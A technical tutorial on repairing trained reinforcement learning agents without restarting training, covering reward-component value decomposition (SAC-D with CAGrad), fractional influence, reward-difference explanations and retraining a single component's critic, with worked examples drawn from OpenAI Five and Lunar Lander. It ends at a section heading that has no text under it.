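# Retraining or Pruning Parts of a Trained Reinforcement Learning Agent Without Restarting Training

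## The parts of a trained agent and what it means to change one in place

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes in some information about its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games or control robots, and as one stage in training many language models.

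One part of a trained agent can be faulty while the others work well. An estimate of future reward may be wrong, a term in the reward may have reinforced unwanted behavior, an input may be useless, or a block of network weights may have stopped learning. The engineer can discard the agent and train another, or change it in place by altering the faulty part and keeping most of the learned parameters.

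Engineers change a trained agent in place because a fresh run can take months, and most of what the agent has learned stays useful. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the training of OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. The team trained it for ten months and changed it in place over twenty times, because restarting after each change would have taken too much time and money.

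### A cleaning robot and its Q-function

A robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway with a nearly empty battery and three steps left in its run. The kitchen has two dirty patches, and each takes one step to clean. With its current charge, the robot can clean one patch and get home, or clean both and run out of power in the kitchen.

The state is everything about this situation that affects what happens next: the robot's position, its charge, the dirt, and the steps remaining. Sensors usually capture only part of the state, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, uses the word observation for this partial description. An action is a move the robot can make, here driving into the kitchen to clean or going to the dock to recharge. The reward is 5 for each clean patch and −20 for a flat battery away from the dock.

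A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a patch that the robot cleans two steps from now adds $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. It also sets the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards have much effect on training, at roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. According to the Stanford course notes *0. RL Basics*, rewards about 100 steps away still matter substantially at $\gamma = 0.99$. In one experiment, Berner and colleagues started from a Dota agent with $\gamma = 0.9993$, which gave a horizon of about three minutes of play at roughly an eighth of a second per step.

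A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The Q-value of driving into the kitchen depends on what the robot does afterwards. If the policy sends it home after the first patch, the trip and the recharging use up the two remaining steps, and the Q-value is 5. If the policy keeps it there, it earns another 5 one step later but runs flat, and the Q-value is $5 + 0.9\,(5 - 20) = -8.5$. Going to the dock first takes one step and leaves two for the two patches, which is worth $0.9 \times 5 + 0.81 \times 5 = 8.55$, so the best policy docks first. The Q-function of the best policy is called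 the optimal Q-function, but an agent in the middle of training has some other policy, and its Q-values describe that policy.

### What a trained agent consists of

Nobody can write out such values by hand for a large task, so neural networks approximate them. Engineers can assemble the pieces in very different ways, as in OpenAI Five and an agent from Sony AI. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes the Sony agent, which was trained on Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad with little fuel.

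The input encoder turns the agent's situation into numbers. In OpenAI Five, it consists of ordinary code that reads the game's state and outputs about 16,000 values, and network layers that condense those values into one vector. The vector goes into an LSTM, a type of layer that carries memory from step to step. The LSTM contains 84% of the model's roughly 159 million parameters.

The policy network, or actor, produces the action probabilities. The critic estimates the Q-function or the simpler value function $V^{\pi}(s)$, which is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy would take. Agents with both networks are called actor-critic agents. Once training stops, the actor can choose actions without the critic, so a bad critic does no further harm until training resumes. Some agents have no separate actor and take the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so critic errors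 affect their behaviour immediately. The Lunar Lander agent uses soft actor-critic, with one policy network, two critics and a slowly updated copy of each critic. Training uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, because a policy trained to favour actions with high estimates also favours those whose estimates are too high by mistake.

The reward is usually a sum of reward components, each multiplied by its component weight. Lunar Lander has nine: penalties for firing the main engine, firing the side engines and crashing, a reward for landing, a bonus for each of the two legs that touches the ground, and shaping terms (intermediate rewards that guide learning) for angle, position and speed. These components are hand-written code, and the trained policy does not use them to choose actions. Deleting one therefore doesn't change the agent's behaviour until training resumes, because the network's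 weights already encode what the agent learned from it.

Most agents also have stored experience. A replay buffer holds past transitions, each recording a state, the action, the reward and the next state, and training draws random batches from it. MacGlashan and colleagues kept up to a million transitions and drew 256 at a time. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by an older version of the policy. OpenAI Five's algorithm, proximal policy optimization, depends far more on fresh data. In small-scale tests of early training, Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight parameter versions, or a few minutes, old. After an agent is changed, its stored experience can therefore be useful or nearly useless, depending on the algorithm.

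The last part is the optimiser's running averages. Both agents use Adam, which keeps an average of recent gradients and of their squares for every parameter and uses them to set the size of each update. These averages affect how the agent learns next but not how it acts, and they only fit a network of the same shape as the one they were computed for.

### Why the value function splits by reward component

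Separate treatment of reward components rests on one identity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $m$ components, $R(s,a)=\sum_{i} w_i R_i(s,a)$, and let the component Q-function $Q_i^{\pi}$ be the Q-function of component $i$ alone under the policy that the whole agent follows. Then, for a fixed policy,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The proof, which MacGlashan and colleagues give in full, takes two lines. Every expectation starts from $s_0=s$, $a_0=a$:

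$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The first line replaces the reward with the sum of its components. The second reorders the sums and uses linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The components can be arbitrarily non-linear in the state, but they must combine by addition. Soft actor-critic's reward includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, which MacGlashan and colleagues treat as another component.

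The words "for a fixed policy" matter because $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the same average, over the same possible futures, in every term. The cleaning robot shows what happens otherwise. Split its reward into dirt (5 per patch, weight 1) and stranding (−1 for a flat battery, weight 20):

| First action, and what follows | Dirt | Stranding | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, then home | 5 | 0 | 5 |
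| Kitchen, then stay | 9.5 | −0.9 | −8.5 |
| Dock, then kitchen | 8.55 | 0 | 8.55 |

Each row describes one course of action, and its components add up to its total. This can fail if each component is instead calculated for the continuation that gives it the highest value. For the kitchen, the dirt component is then 9.5, which requires the robot to stay, and the stranding component is 0, which requires it to go home. Their sum of 9.5 is higher than the dock's 8.55, so the robot would drive into the kitchen even though no policy can achieve that total.

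Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent reaches a globally optimal policy when its components learn with Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally when they learn with Q-learning. Sarsa moves each component's estimate toward the value of the action that the whole agent takes next, while Q-learning moves it toward the value of the next action that is best for that component alone. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also learns a separate Q-function for each component and computes the policy from their sum. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses the same linearity to split a policy's Q-function by time step as well as by component.

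The identity holds for the true Q-functions, but an agent has only estimates $\hat Q_i$, so the error in the composite Q-function is $\sum_i w_i(\hat Q_i - Q_i^{\pi})$. One bad estimate shifts the total by its own error times its weight, and repairing it leaves the other terms unchanged. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so they may not be visible in the total alone.

The second consequence is that an engineer can change the weights, which are separate from the component Q-functions, and immediately calculate the current policy's value under the new reward. This calculation does not show what the agent will do after further training, which MacGlashan and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Suppose the stranding weight in the example is set to zero. For a policy that goes home after one patch, the old estimates still give 5 for the kitchen and 8.55 for the dock, so it looks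 as if the robot will choose to dock. But without the penalty, the robot learns during retraining to stay in the kitchen, which raises the value of going there to 9.5, and the retrained robot ends its run with a flat battery.

### How the parts depend on one another

The policy changes during ordinary training unless someone freezes it. Training has two steps, which either alternate or run at the same time. Policy evaluation fits the critic to the current policy by moving $Q(s,a)$ toward the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state and the policy's next action. Policy improvement shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. When the policy changes, the critic's targets change too, even though the task and the reward stay the same.

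This loop tends to correct a critic's overestimates faster than its underestimates. If the robot's critic rates the kitchen too high, the policy shifts toward going there, and the new transitions added to the buffer tend to pull the estimate down. An estimate that is too low can last much longer, because the robot stops going there and collects no data that would correct it. Retraining a critic on whatever is already in the buffer can therefore leave underestimates uncorrected.

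Shared layers tie the parts together more directly. In OpenAI Five, one LSTM feeds both the policy and value outputs, so a gradient that corrects the value estimate also changes the policy's input. Retraining the critic alone therefore requires freezing the LSTM. In the Lunar Lander agent, the policy and critics are separate networks, so it is easy to freeze one while training the other. But the component estimates are separate outputs on shared hidden layers and can interfere with each other. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this in Ant, a simulated walking robot. Few episodes ended in failure, so the buffer held few such endings. The component estimates for them were badly wrong, and the resulting large gradients destabilised learning. The agent with split estimates did much worse than plain soft actor-critic until the researchers added a method that reduces the effect of conflicting gradients.

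### Partial retraining, pruning, rollback and restart

Partial retraining trains one part again while the others stay frozen or mostly unchanged. It suits a part that the agent needs but that has learned the wrong thing. In a small example, MacGlashan and colleagues recorded 2,000 flights by a policy that could already land, then fitted new value models for the landing reward alone. Resetting a layer to random values and training it again also counts as partial retraining, because the layer stays in the network.

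Pruning permanently removes a part of the agent, such as a reward component, an input feature, a unit or a single weight. It makes sense when the agent would be no worse without that part. But the remaining parts learned in its presence and may rely on it. Berner and colleagues' method required the agent to play exactly as well after a change as before, and they could not fit most removals of parameters into it. Most of their successful changes to OpenAI Five were additions, such as new observations, new game items and an LSTM of twice the size. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that a trained agent can still work after heavy alteration, but much weaker evidence that it can do so after parts are removed.

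Rollback returns the agent to a saved earlier version. It doesn't repair the agent, but it can undo a failed repair. Berner and colleagues report many unsuccessful attempts at changes besides the twenty-odd that succeeded, and only 180 days of the ten months were spent training, partly because of reverts. Restoring the network parameters without the matching optimiser averages, buffer and component weights brings back the old behaviour, but training from that point will not go as it did before.

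A restart trains a new agent from random parameters. It discards all the old agent's skills along with the fault, and keeps only what the engineers have learned about the task, the code and the settings. Berner and colleagues restarted training once, at the end of the project, to compare a new agent with the one they had repeatedly changed.

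## Finding the component at fault

An ordinary critic outputs one number for a state and an action, so an engineer can't tell from it which reward component is causing the problem. To find out, the engineer needs a separate value estimate for each component. They can then measure how well each estimate matches the rewards the agent receives, and how much each component affects the agent's choice of action.

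### A critic with one output per component

MacGlashan and colleagues built such a critic into soft actor-critic (SAC) and called the result SAC-D. Their method suits many actor-critic algorithms. The critic has one output per reward component. Each output learns from its component's reward through the algorithm's usual update, and the policy uses the weighted sum of the outputs. The environment must therefore return a list of rewards instead of their total. The code for the environments they used already calculated the components before adding them, so they only had to expose the list.

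SAC's bonus for staying random, called the entropy bonus, also gets an output, so an agent with $m$ reward components has $m+1$ critic outputs. One update works like this:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the replay buffer. Each holds a state $s$, an action $a$, the component rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Sample a next action $a'$ from the current policy and append the entropy bonus $r_{m+1}=-\gamma\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.
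3. Calculate the composite Q-value of $(s',a')$ with each of the two target critics (the slowly updated copies), and select the one with the lower total.
4. Set every component's target from that one critic: $y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$.
5. Move each output of both trained critics toward its target by reducing $\tfrac12\big(Q_i(s,a)-y_i\big)^2$.
6. Shift the policy toward actions with a higher composite value, using the lower of the two critics' totals plus the entropy bonus.
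7. Move the target critics a small step toward the trained ones.

Anyone who implements this from the paper should check the sign of the bonus in step 2. The bonus has no minus sign in the published pseudocode, but it has one in the paper's formula for ordinary SAC.

Step 3 uses all the component estimates from the critic with the lower total, rather than taking the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose one critic estimates 10 for landing and −4 for fuel, and the other estimates 7 and −2. Their totals are 6 and 5, so SAC-D uses 7 and −2. Taking the lower estimate for each component would give 7 and −4, a total of 3 that neither critic predicts. The policy update uses only the total, so only the total needs protection from overestimates. MacGlashan and colleagues also tested taking the minimum for each component, under the name SAC-D-Naive, and it did significantly worse than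 SAC.

### Conflicting gradients

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu et al., 2021) introduces CAGrad, a method for reducing interference between outputs that share hidden layers. CAGrad was designed for networks that learn several tasks at once, and SAC-D can use it by treating each component as a task.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of component $i$'s loss with respect to the shared parameters, and $g_0$ the average of these gradients. Ordinary training takes a small step along $-g_0$, which increases component $i$'s loss whenever $\langle g_i,g_0\rangle<0$. CAGrad instead steps along $-d$, where $d$ solves

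$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ \langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The quantity $\langle g_i,d\rangle$ is the rate at which component $i$'s loss falls. CAGrad searches near the average gradient for the direction $d$ that maximizes the smallest of these rates. The constant $c$ sets how far from the average it can search.

If two components have gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, their average is $(1.5,0.5)$. A step along it reduces the first loss at a rate of 6 but increases the second at a rate of 1. With $c=0.5$, the value MacGlashan and colleagues used, CAGrad's update is roughly $(0.94,1.06)$. The first loss then falls more slowly, at a rate of 3.8, but the second now falls too, at a rate of 0.1.

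At $c=0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent. Liu and colleagues proved that for any $c$ below 1, with smooth losses and a small enough step, it still converges to a stationary point of the average loss. At $c\ge 1$ this guarantee weakens, and training may stop at any point where no small step improves every loss at once. They also showed that the search for $d$ can be reduced to one unknown per component, even though $d$ has one entry per network parameter. CAGrad needs each component's gradient separately, which normally takes one backward pass per component.

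### The cost of splitting the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC-D with SAC on eight simulated control tasks: Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, Bipedal Walker Hardcore (the same two-legged robot on a course with obstacles), Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker 2D, Ant and Humanoid. They ran ten trials of each algorithm with settings previously published for SAC, and scored the last ten saved policies of each run. Across all the tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its scores varied more.

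SAC-D with CAGrad had its clearest win on Bipedal Walker Hardcore. Data collection and learning ran at different speeds on separate machines, so the two algorithms could have learned from different data. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one update per environment step, and it was still ahead after a million updates. They do not claim that splitting the critic improves learning in general.

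Ant was the clear failure for SAC-D without CAGrad, because the critic had seen too few episodes that end early. To test this explanation, MacGlashan and colleagues trained SAC and SAC-D on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both did better, and the gap between them shrank a great deal. The researchers suggest that SAC copes better with the original task because the reward components partly cancel in its composite value. When an episode ends, the robot loses all future reward for moving forward but also avoids all future penalties for using its motors, so the composite value changes less than its parts do. CAGrad solved the problem by giving components with large losses a smaller share of the update.

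CAGrad accounts for most of the added computing time. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. At those speeds, a million steps would take about 1.6, 2 and 10.7 hours. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra optimisation problem at every step, which they solved with a general-purpose solver. Liu and colleagues found that with fewer than ten tasks, solving this problem usually takes far less time than a backward pass. The critics in SAC-D have only two hidden layers of 256 units, so their backward passes are unusually fast, and a faster solver might recover much of the lost speed.

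A more controlled test showed that splitting the reward can make the policy worse. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, trained agents to manage a simulated account with two assets. The reward had four components: return, and penalties for falls in the account's value, trading volume and estimated risk. Both versions of the agent had the same critic network with four outputs. One version trained each output on its own reward component, and the other trained only the sum of the outputs on the total reward. Over 30 paired runs, component training lowered the risk-adjusted return in the test conditions with a change in risk, and it increased the account's largest fall in value by 1.5 percentage points.

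The two versions minimise different losses. If $\delta_i$ is the error in component $i$, component training reduces $\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i^2$, while training on the total reduces $\tfrac12(\sum_i\delta_i)^2$. When one estimate is 3 too high and another is 3 too low, the first loss is 9 and the second is zero. So component training uses part of a small network's capacity to correct errors that don't affect the policy.

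This agent had 468 critic parameters, no replay buffer, no target critics and no CAGrad, so the result may not apply to SAC-D. In a very different setting, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that separate value outputs did better than a single shared one on all three rewards used to train an image generator. Whether splitting helps or harms seems to depend on the network and the task. An engineer who only wants a diagnosis can avoid the risk by training the component critics separately, without changing the policy's own critic.

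### Agents that have only one critic

An existing agent usually has a single critic, but the engineer can add component critics without changing how the agent acts. The engineer freezes the policy, changes the reward code to return a list of components, records new episodes, and trains a new network to predict each component's discounted return from the state and action. MacGlashan and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used flights by a fixed policy to fit value models for the landing reward.

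The recorded episodes need some variety in the actions. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the new critics have no data for estimating the value of other actions there. Recording with the policy's normal exploration switched on solves this, but the estimates then describe the exploring policy. The weighted sum of the new estimates should be close to the old critic's output. For a SAC agent, that sum has to include the entropy bonus.

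With a good simulator, the engineer can skip the new critics. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the actions of a trained SAC agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the reward code so that it returns each component separately, and a second one checks the result. The system then simulates what happens after a chosen action and adds up each component's rewards. The simulation also shows when each reward arrives, so an engineer can see, for example, that an action lowers the reward now and raises it twenty steps later. If the task has much randomness, the engineer needs many simulations, because each one shows only one possible future.

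Some newer robot agents already have the necessary outputs. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) extends proximal policy optimization with a separate value output for each reward component, and *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) does the same for each of three groups of rewards. Because these outputs estimate the value of a state and not of an action, they can show whether a prediction is wrong but not how a component affects the choice of action. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) splits an action-value critic into one output for the task and one for grasping, which would allow both checks.

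If the environment gives only the total reward, the agent has to learn how to split it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on six Atari games with two or three value outputs and a loss that pushes the outputs to favour different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, one output tracked rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other tracked shooting sharks. The researchers had to watch the agent play to discover what each output meant. Because the method shapes the network from the start of training, it is little help with an agent that has already been trained.

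### Comparing predictions with returns

The diagnosis starts with the accuracy of each estimate. The engineer runs the frozen policy and calculates, for every component and every time step, the discounted return that actually followed:

$$G_{i,t}=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,r_{i,t+k}.$$

Plotting $G_{i,t}$ against the prediction $Q_i(s_t,a_t)$ shows which component is wrong and when in the episode. The return from a single episode can differ from a correct prediction by chance, so the comparison needs many episodes. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the calculated return also leaves out later rewards that the critic correctly included, which can make a correct prediction appear wrong.

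Checking a component's sign is even simpler. A penalty can never be positive, yet critics sometimes predict positive values for one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) found large positive estimates for penalties such as the one for high speed in Lunar Lander. They traced the error to the Adam optimiser, whose adaptive step sizes can produce small positive values early in training, which then entered the targets for later updates and grew. The error would have gone unnoticed in a composite estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version in their crash predictions. They also found that their agent's landing predictions went flat after touchdown because an input was missing.

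A persistent gap between predicted and actual return means that the value estimate is at fault, whether from a missing input, too little data or errors in the targets. If the predictions are accurate but the agent still behaves badly, the fault is more likely to be in the reward components or their weights, and looking at each component's influence helps to narrow it down.

### The influence of a component

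Ideally, the influence of a component would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without that component:

$$I_i^*(s)=\big\|\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\big\|.$$

This would require training a new agent for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues use two approximations. They keep the current policy's Q-functions and ask only how the best action would change if component $i$ were removed from the sum. They also replace the search for the best action with a single gradient step of size $\lambda$ from the current policy's preferred action $\bar a$.

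With all components, the step ends at $\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)$. Without component $i$, it ends at $\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)$, where $Q_{\neg i}=\sum_{j\ne i}w_jQ_j$. Influence is the distance between these two points. The $\bar a$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\|.$$

This is the formula that MacGlashan and colleagues give, and it simplifies further. Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by the term $w_iQ_i$,

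$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\big\|.$$

A component's influence is the step size times its absolute weight times the length of the gradient of its value $Q_i$ with respect to the action. Influence depends on how steeply the value changes with the action, not on how large it is, so a survival bonus worth 50 whatever the agent does has no influence.

To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each one's influence by the sum over all components and call the result fractional influence. The step size cancels in this division. Sony's public code for SAC-D includes a function that calculates fractional influence for any state and action.

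Fractional influence is easy to misread. For example, an agent might have a two-dimensional action and three components, each with weight 1, whose gradients are $(3,0)$, $(-2.5,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$. The gradients' lengths are 3, 2.5 and 0.1, so the components' fractional influences are about 54, 45 and 2 percent.

| Components removed | Remaining gradient | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.1) | – |
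| A | (−2.5, 0.1) | 3 |
| B | (3, 0.1) | 2.5 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 |
| A and B | (0, 0.1) | 0.5 |

Removing A alone reverses the direction of the policy update. A and B together account for 98 percent of the influence, but removing both changes the gradient by only 0.5 because their gradients point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. A forward-motion reward and a penalty for motor use often oppose each other like this. Before removing several components, an engineer should therefore measure their combined effect by adding their weighted gradients and taking the length of the sum.

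Some cancellation is normal in a well-trained agent. If $\bar a$ lies inside the allowed range and maximises the composite Q-function, the weighted gradients add up to zero. Each one is then balanced by the others, so no component's share can exceed one half. A share well above one half suggests that the action is at the edge of its range or that the policy has not reached the maximum.

### Readings from two simulated tasks

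On Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs. The crash penalty had a large share of the influence at first but a smaller one later, which suggests that the agents learned early to avoid crashes. The landing reward had almost no influence at first. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large share throughout, so the agents may have relied too much on them. Several components never gained much influence, and the researchers concluded that these might be unnecessary or need more attention.

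One analysis followed a trained agent through a single episode of Bipedal Walker Hardcore. The reward for moving forward almost always outweighed the penalty for falling. When the robot was about to fall into a pit, the penalty outweighed the reward until the robot regained its balance. The same thing happened later when the robot reached an obstacle it couldn't pass. The agent stood still there because it could gain nothing by moving and would lose by falling. If the obstacle is passable, this pattern suggests that the agent explored too little, not that a component weight was wrong.

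Early in training on the same task, the penalty for falling was instead the dominant influence, and the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. The agents had learned that moving leads to falls but not yet that it leads to progress. MacGlashan and colleagues took this as a sign that the penalty was suppressing exploration, so they started training with a much lower weight for it.

A component with low influence may still be necessary. It may matter only in rare states, which have little effect on its average influence. For example, a crash penalty with 90 percent of the influence in one state out of a hundred and none elsewhere has a mean share of 0.9 percent. A sparse reward has no influence until the agent has earned it, because until then the critic predicts roughly zero for every action. The landing reward on Lunar Lander had no influence at first, even though landing is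 the goal of the task.

Influence also measures only how a component's Q-function changes near the chosen action. Suppose a penalty applies only above a certain motor force, and the policy has learned to stay well below it. The penalty's Q-function can then be flat around the chosen action, giving it zero influence, even though the agent would exceed the limit after some retraining without the penalty. An engineer should therefore check the highest influence values as well as the average, and include states close to failure in the sample. Even then, the results only identify candidates for removal.

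### Explanations for discrete actions

A gradient with respect to the action requires actions that vary continuously. When an agent picks from a short list, such as which engine to fire, Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions directly. Their reward difference explanation (RDX) lists, for every component, how much more of that component's reward the agent expects from action $a_1$ than from $a_2$:

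$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_i(s,a_1)-Q_i(s,a_2).$$

Here the component weights are already part of the rewards. Positive entries are reasons for $a_1$, and negative entries are reasons against it.

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens the list when there are many components. Let $d$ be the total magnitude of the negative entries. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of positive entries whose sum exceeds $d$. Let $v$ be the sum of the positive part without its smallest entry. The negative part is the smallest set of negative entries whose total magnitude exceeds $v$, and it shows why the positive part can't be any smaller.

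Suppose a lander's critic assigns a higher value to firing the main engine than to doing nothing, with differences of +4 for speed, +3 for position, +0.5 for crashing, −4.5 for fuel and −0.5 for angle. The negative differences total 5. Speed alone doesn't outweigh them, but speed and position together come to 7, so these two form the positive part. Without position, only 4 is left, and the fuel difference of 4.5 exceeds that, so fuel alone is the negative part. The crash component is left out because the decision would be the same without it.

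Juozapaitis and colleagues found this pattern in their own Lunar Lander agents. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the explanations consisted of the shaping terms for speed and distance. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar pattern using a different algorithm, continuous actions and a different measure, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

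These explanations are only as accurate as the component estimates. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three ways of training them. In Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), each component's estimate assumes that the next action will be the best one for that component, the same error that sent the cleaning robot into the kitchen. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its estimates for walking into the wall included the rewards for both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, while its estimates for stepping onto the treasure included only the treasure, because that step would have ended the episode. The version based on Sarsa learned a good policy, but its estimates were for an agent that still made random exploratory moves.

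Their preferred method, drQ, finds the next action with the highest total value across components and uses it to update every component. They proved that in small problems, where a table can hold every value, the component estimates converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. There is no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world the network version came very close to the true values.

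RDX and MSX are still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six groups of researchers who combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes an earlier user study in which reward decomposition improved people's understanding of an agent's behaviour. That study did not test whether it helped people repair the agent, which is harder than understanding it.

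### Tracing a fault to the training data

Even a sound component can mistrain the agent through a few bad experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates how much each record in a round of training helped or harmed agents trained with proximal policy optimization on six tasks, including Lunar Lander. The most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates, meaning the critic was wrong about how much better an action was than the policy's average. Some estimates had the wrong sign, and others were far too large. This is another reason to check the value estimates before changing the reward.

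*D'BEAST* (2026) applies a more exact method to agents that learn to drive. The method replays a saved training log, leaving out either one update or only the penalty in that update. If the agent's later decision changes in both cases, the penalty was responsible. If it changes only when the whole update is left out, the rest of the experience mattered more. The method requires a log complete enough to reproduce the training run, and the engineer must have started saving it before the fault appeared.

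*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) investigates why language models' summaries lose their emotional tone during reinforcement learning. It splits the gradient of the training loss into parts from the reward, the penalty for drifting away from the original model, and clipping, which limits the size of each policy update. It then estimates how much each part raised or lowered the probability of individual words. The method resembles influence, but the parts are harder to separate. Clipping normally acts on the term that carries the reward rather than adding a separate one, so an engineer can't remove either the clipping or the reward and assume the other will stay the same.

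## Retraining the value function of one reward component

If the diagnosis finds a fault only in one component's value estimate, the engineer can retrain that estimate alone. The fitting is close to ordinary supervised learning. The difficulty is that the corrected estimate changes which actions look best, while the other components' estimates are still based on the agent's old choices.

For example, a delivery robot outside a loading bay can drive up a ramp through the bay (action $a$) or go around by a flat corridor (action $b$). Its critic has separate outputs for deliveries, battery use and collisions. The code for the collision penalty ignored light knocks against pallets, so the critic has learned too small a penalty for the ramp. The values below include the component weights.

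| Action in state $s$ | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (ramp), old estimate | 10 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| $a$ (ramp), true value | 10 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| $b$ (corridor) | 7 | −1 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

With the old estimate the robot takes the ramp, and with the corrected one it takes the corridor.

### Freezing the policy

The engineer first saves the agent and freezes its policy. If the policy keeps changing during the repair, the correct value for the output changes too. If SAC is adjusting $\alpha$, the size of its entropy bonus, the engineer should also hold that constant.

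Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of algorithms in which every output learns from the next action with the highest total value. They warn that only the recombined total is then meaningful, so a single output can't be read as, for example, the expected return from its reward. This warning is fair while the agent's policy is still changing, because each output then mixes the consequences of many policies, but it is too strong for a frozen policy. When the policy is frozen, each output has the fixed target $r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a')$, with $a'$ always drawn from that policy, and the only solution is that component's expected return.

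If an agent has no separate actor, the engineer keeps one copy of the old critic to choose actions and trains another. If the agent has to stay in use during retraining, it can leave the faulty output out of the total. *Strategy Masking* (2025) steers behaviour this way, hiding chosen value outputs from an agent when it picks actions. Leaving out the collision output would not help the delivery robot, because the ramp would still have the higher total, 8 to 6.

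### Correcting the stored rewards

If the reward code was wrong, the engineer corrects it and recalculates the component's reward for every transition in the replay buffer. If the code was right and the estimate is wrong for another reason, such as a missing input, the stored rewards can stay. Recalculation works only if each transition contains everything the new code needs. Transitions usually include positions and speeds but may not include the force of a knock, in which case the robot has to collect new data. It also needs new data if the correction changes when an episode ends. For example, if a knock now ends the episode, the steps recorded after a knock could no longer happen.

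A corrected buffer still holds experience from earlier versions of the policy, including failures that are rare under the current version. Fresh episodes take time on the robot or simulator, but they show which states the frozen policy visits.

Some corrections need little or no training. If the penalty was too small by a constant factor, the engineer can multiply the output by that factor. If the new reward is the old one plus a correction, $R_i'=R_i+D_i$, linearity of expectation gives

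$$Q_i'^{\,\pi}(s,a)=Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)+Q_{D_i}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The engineer can therefore leave the old output unchanged and train an extra one on $D_i$. In the delivery example, the extra output should converge to −5 for the ramp and 0 for the corridor. Deleting the extra output undoes the repair. Both this method and the recalculated buffer follow from the definitions, but MacGlashan and colleagues tested neither.

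### Choosing which weights to train

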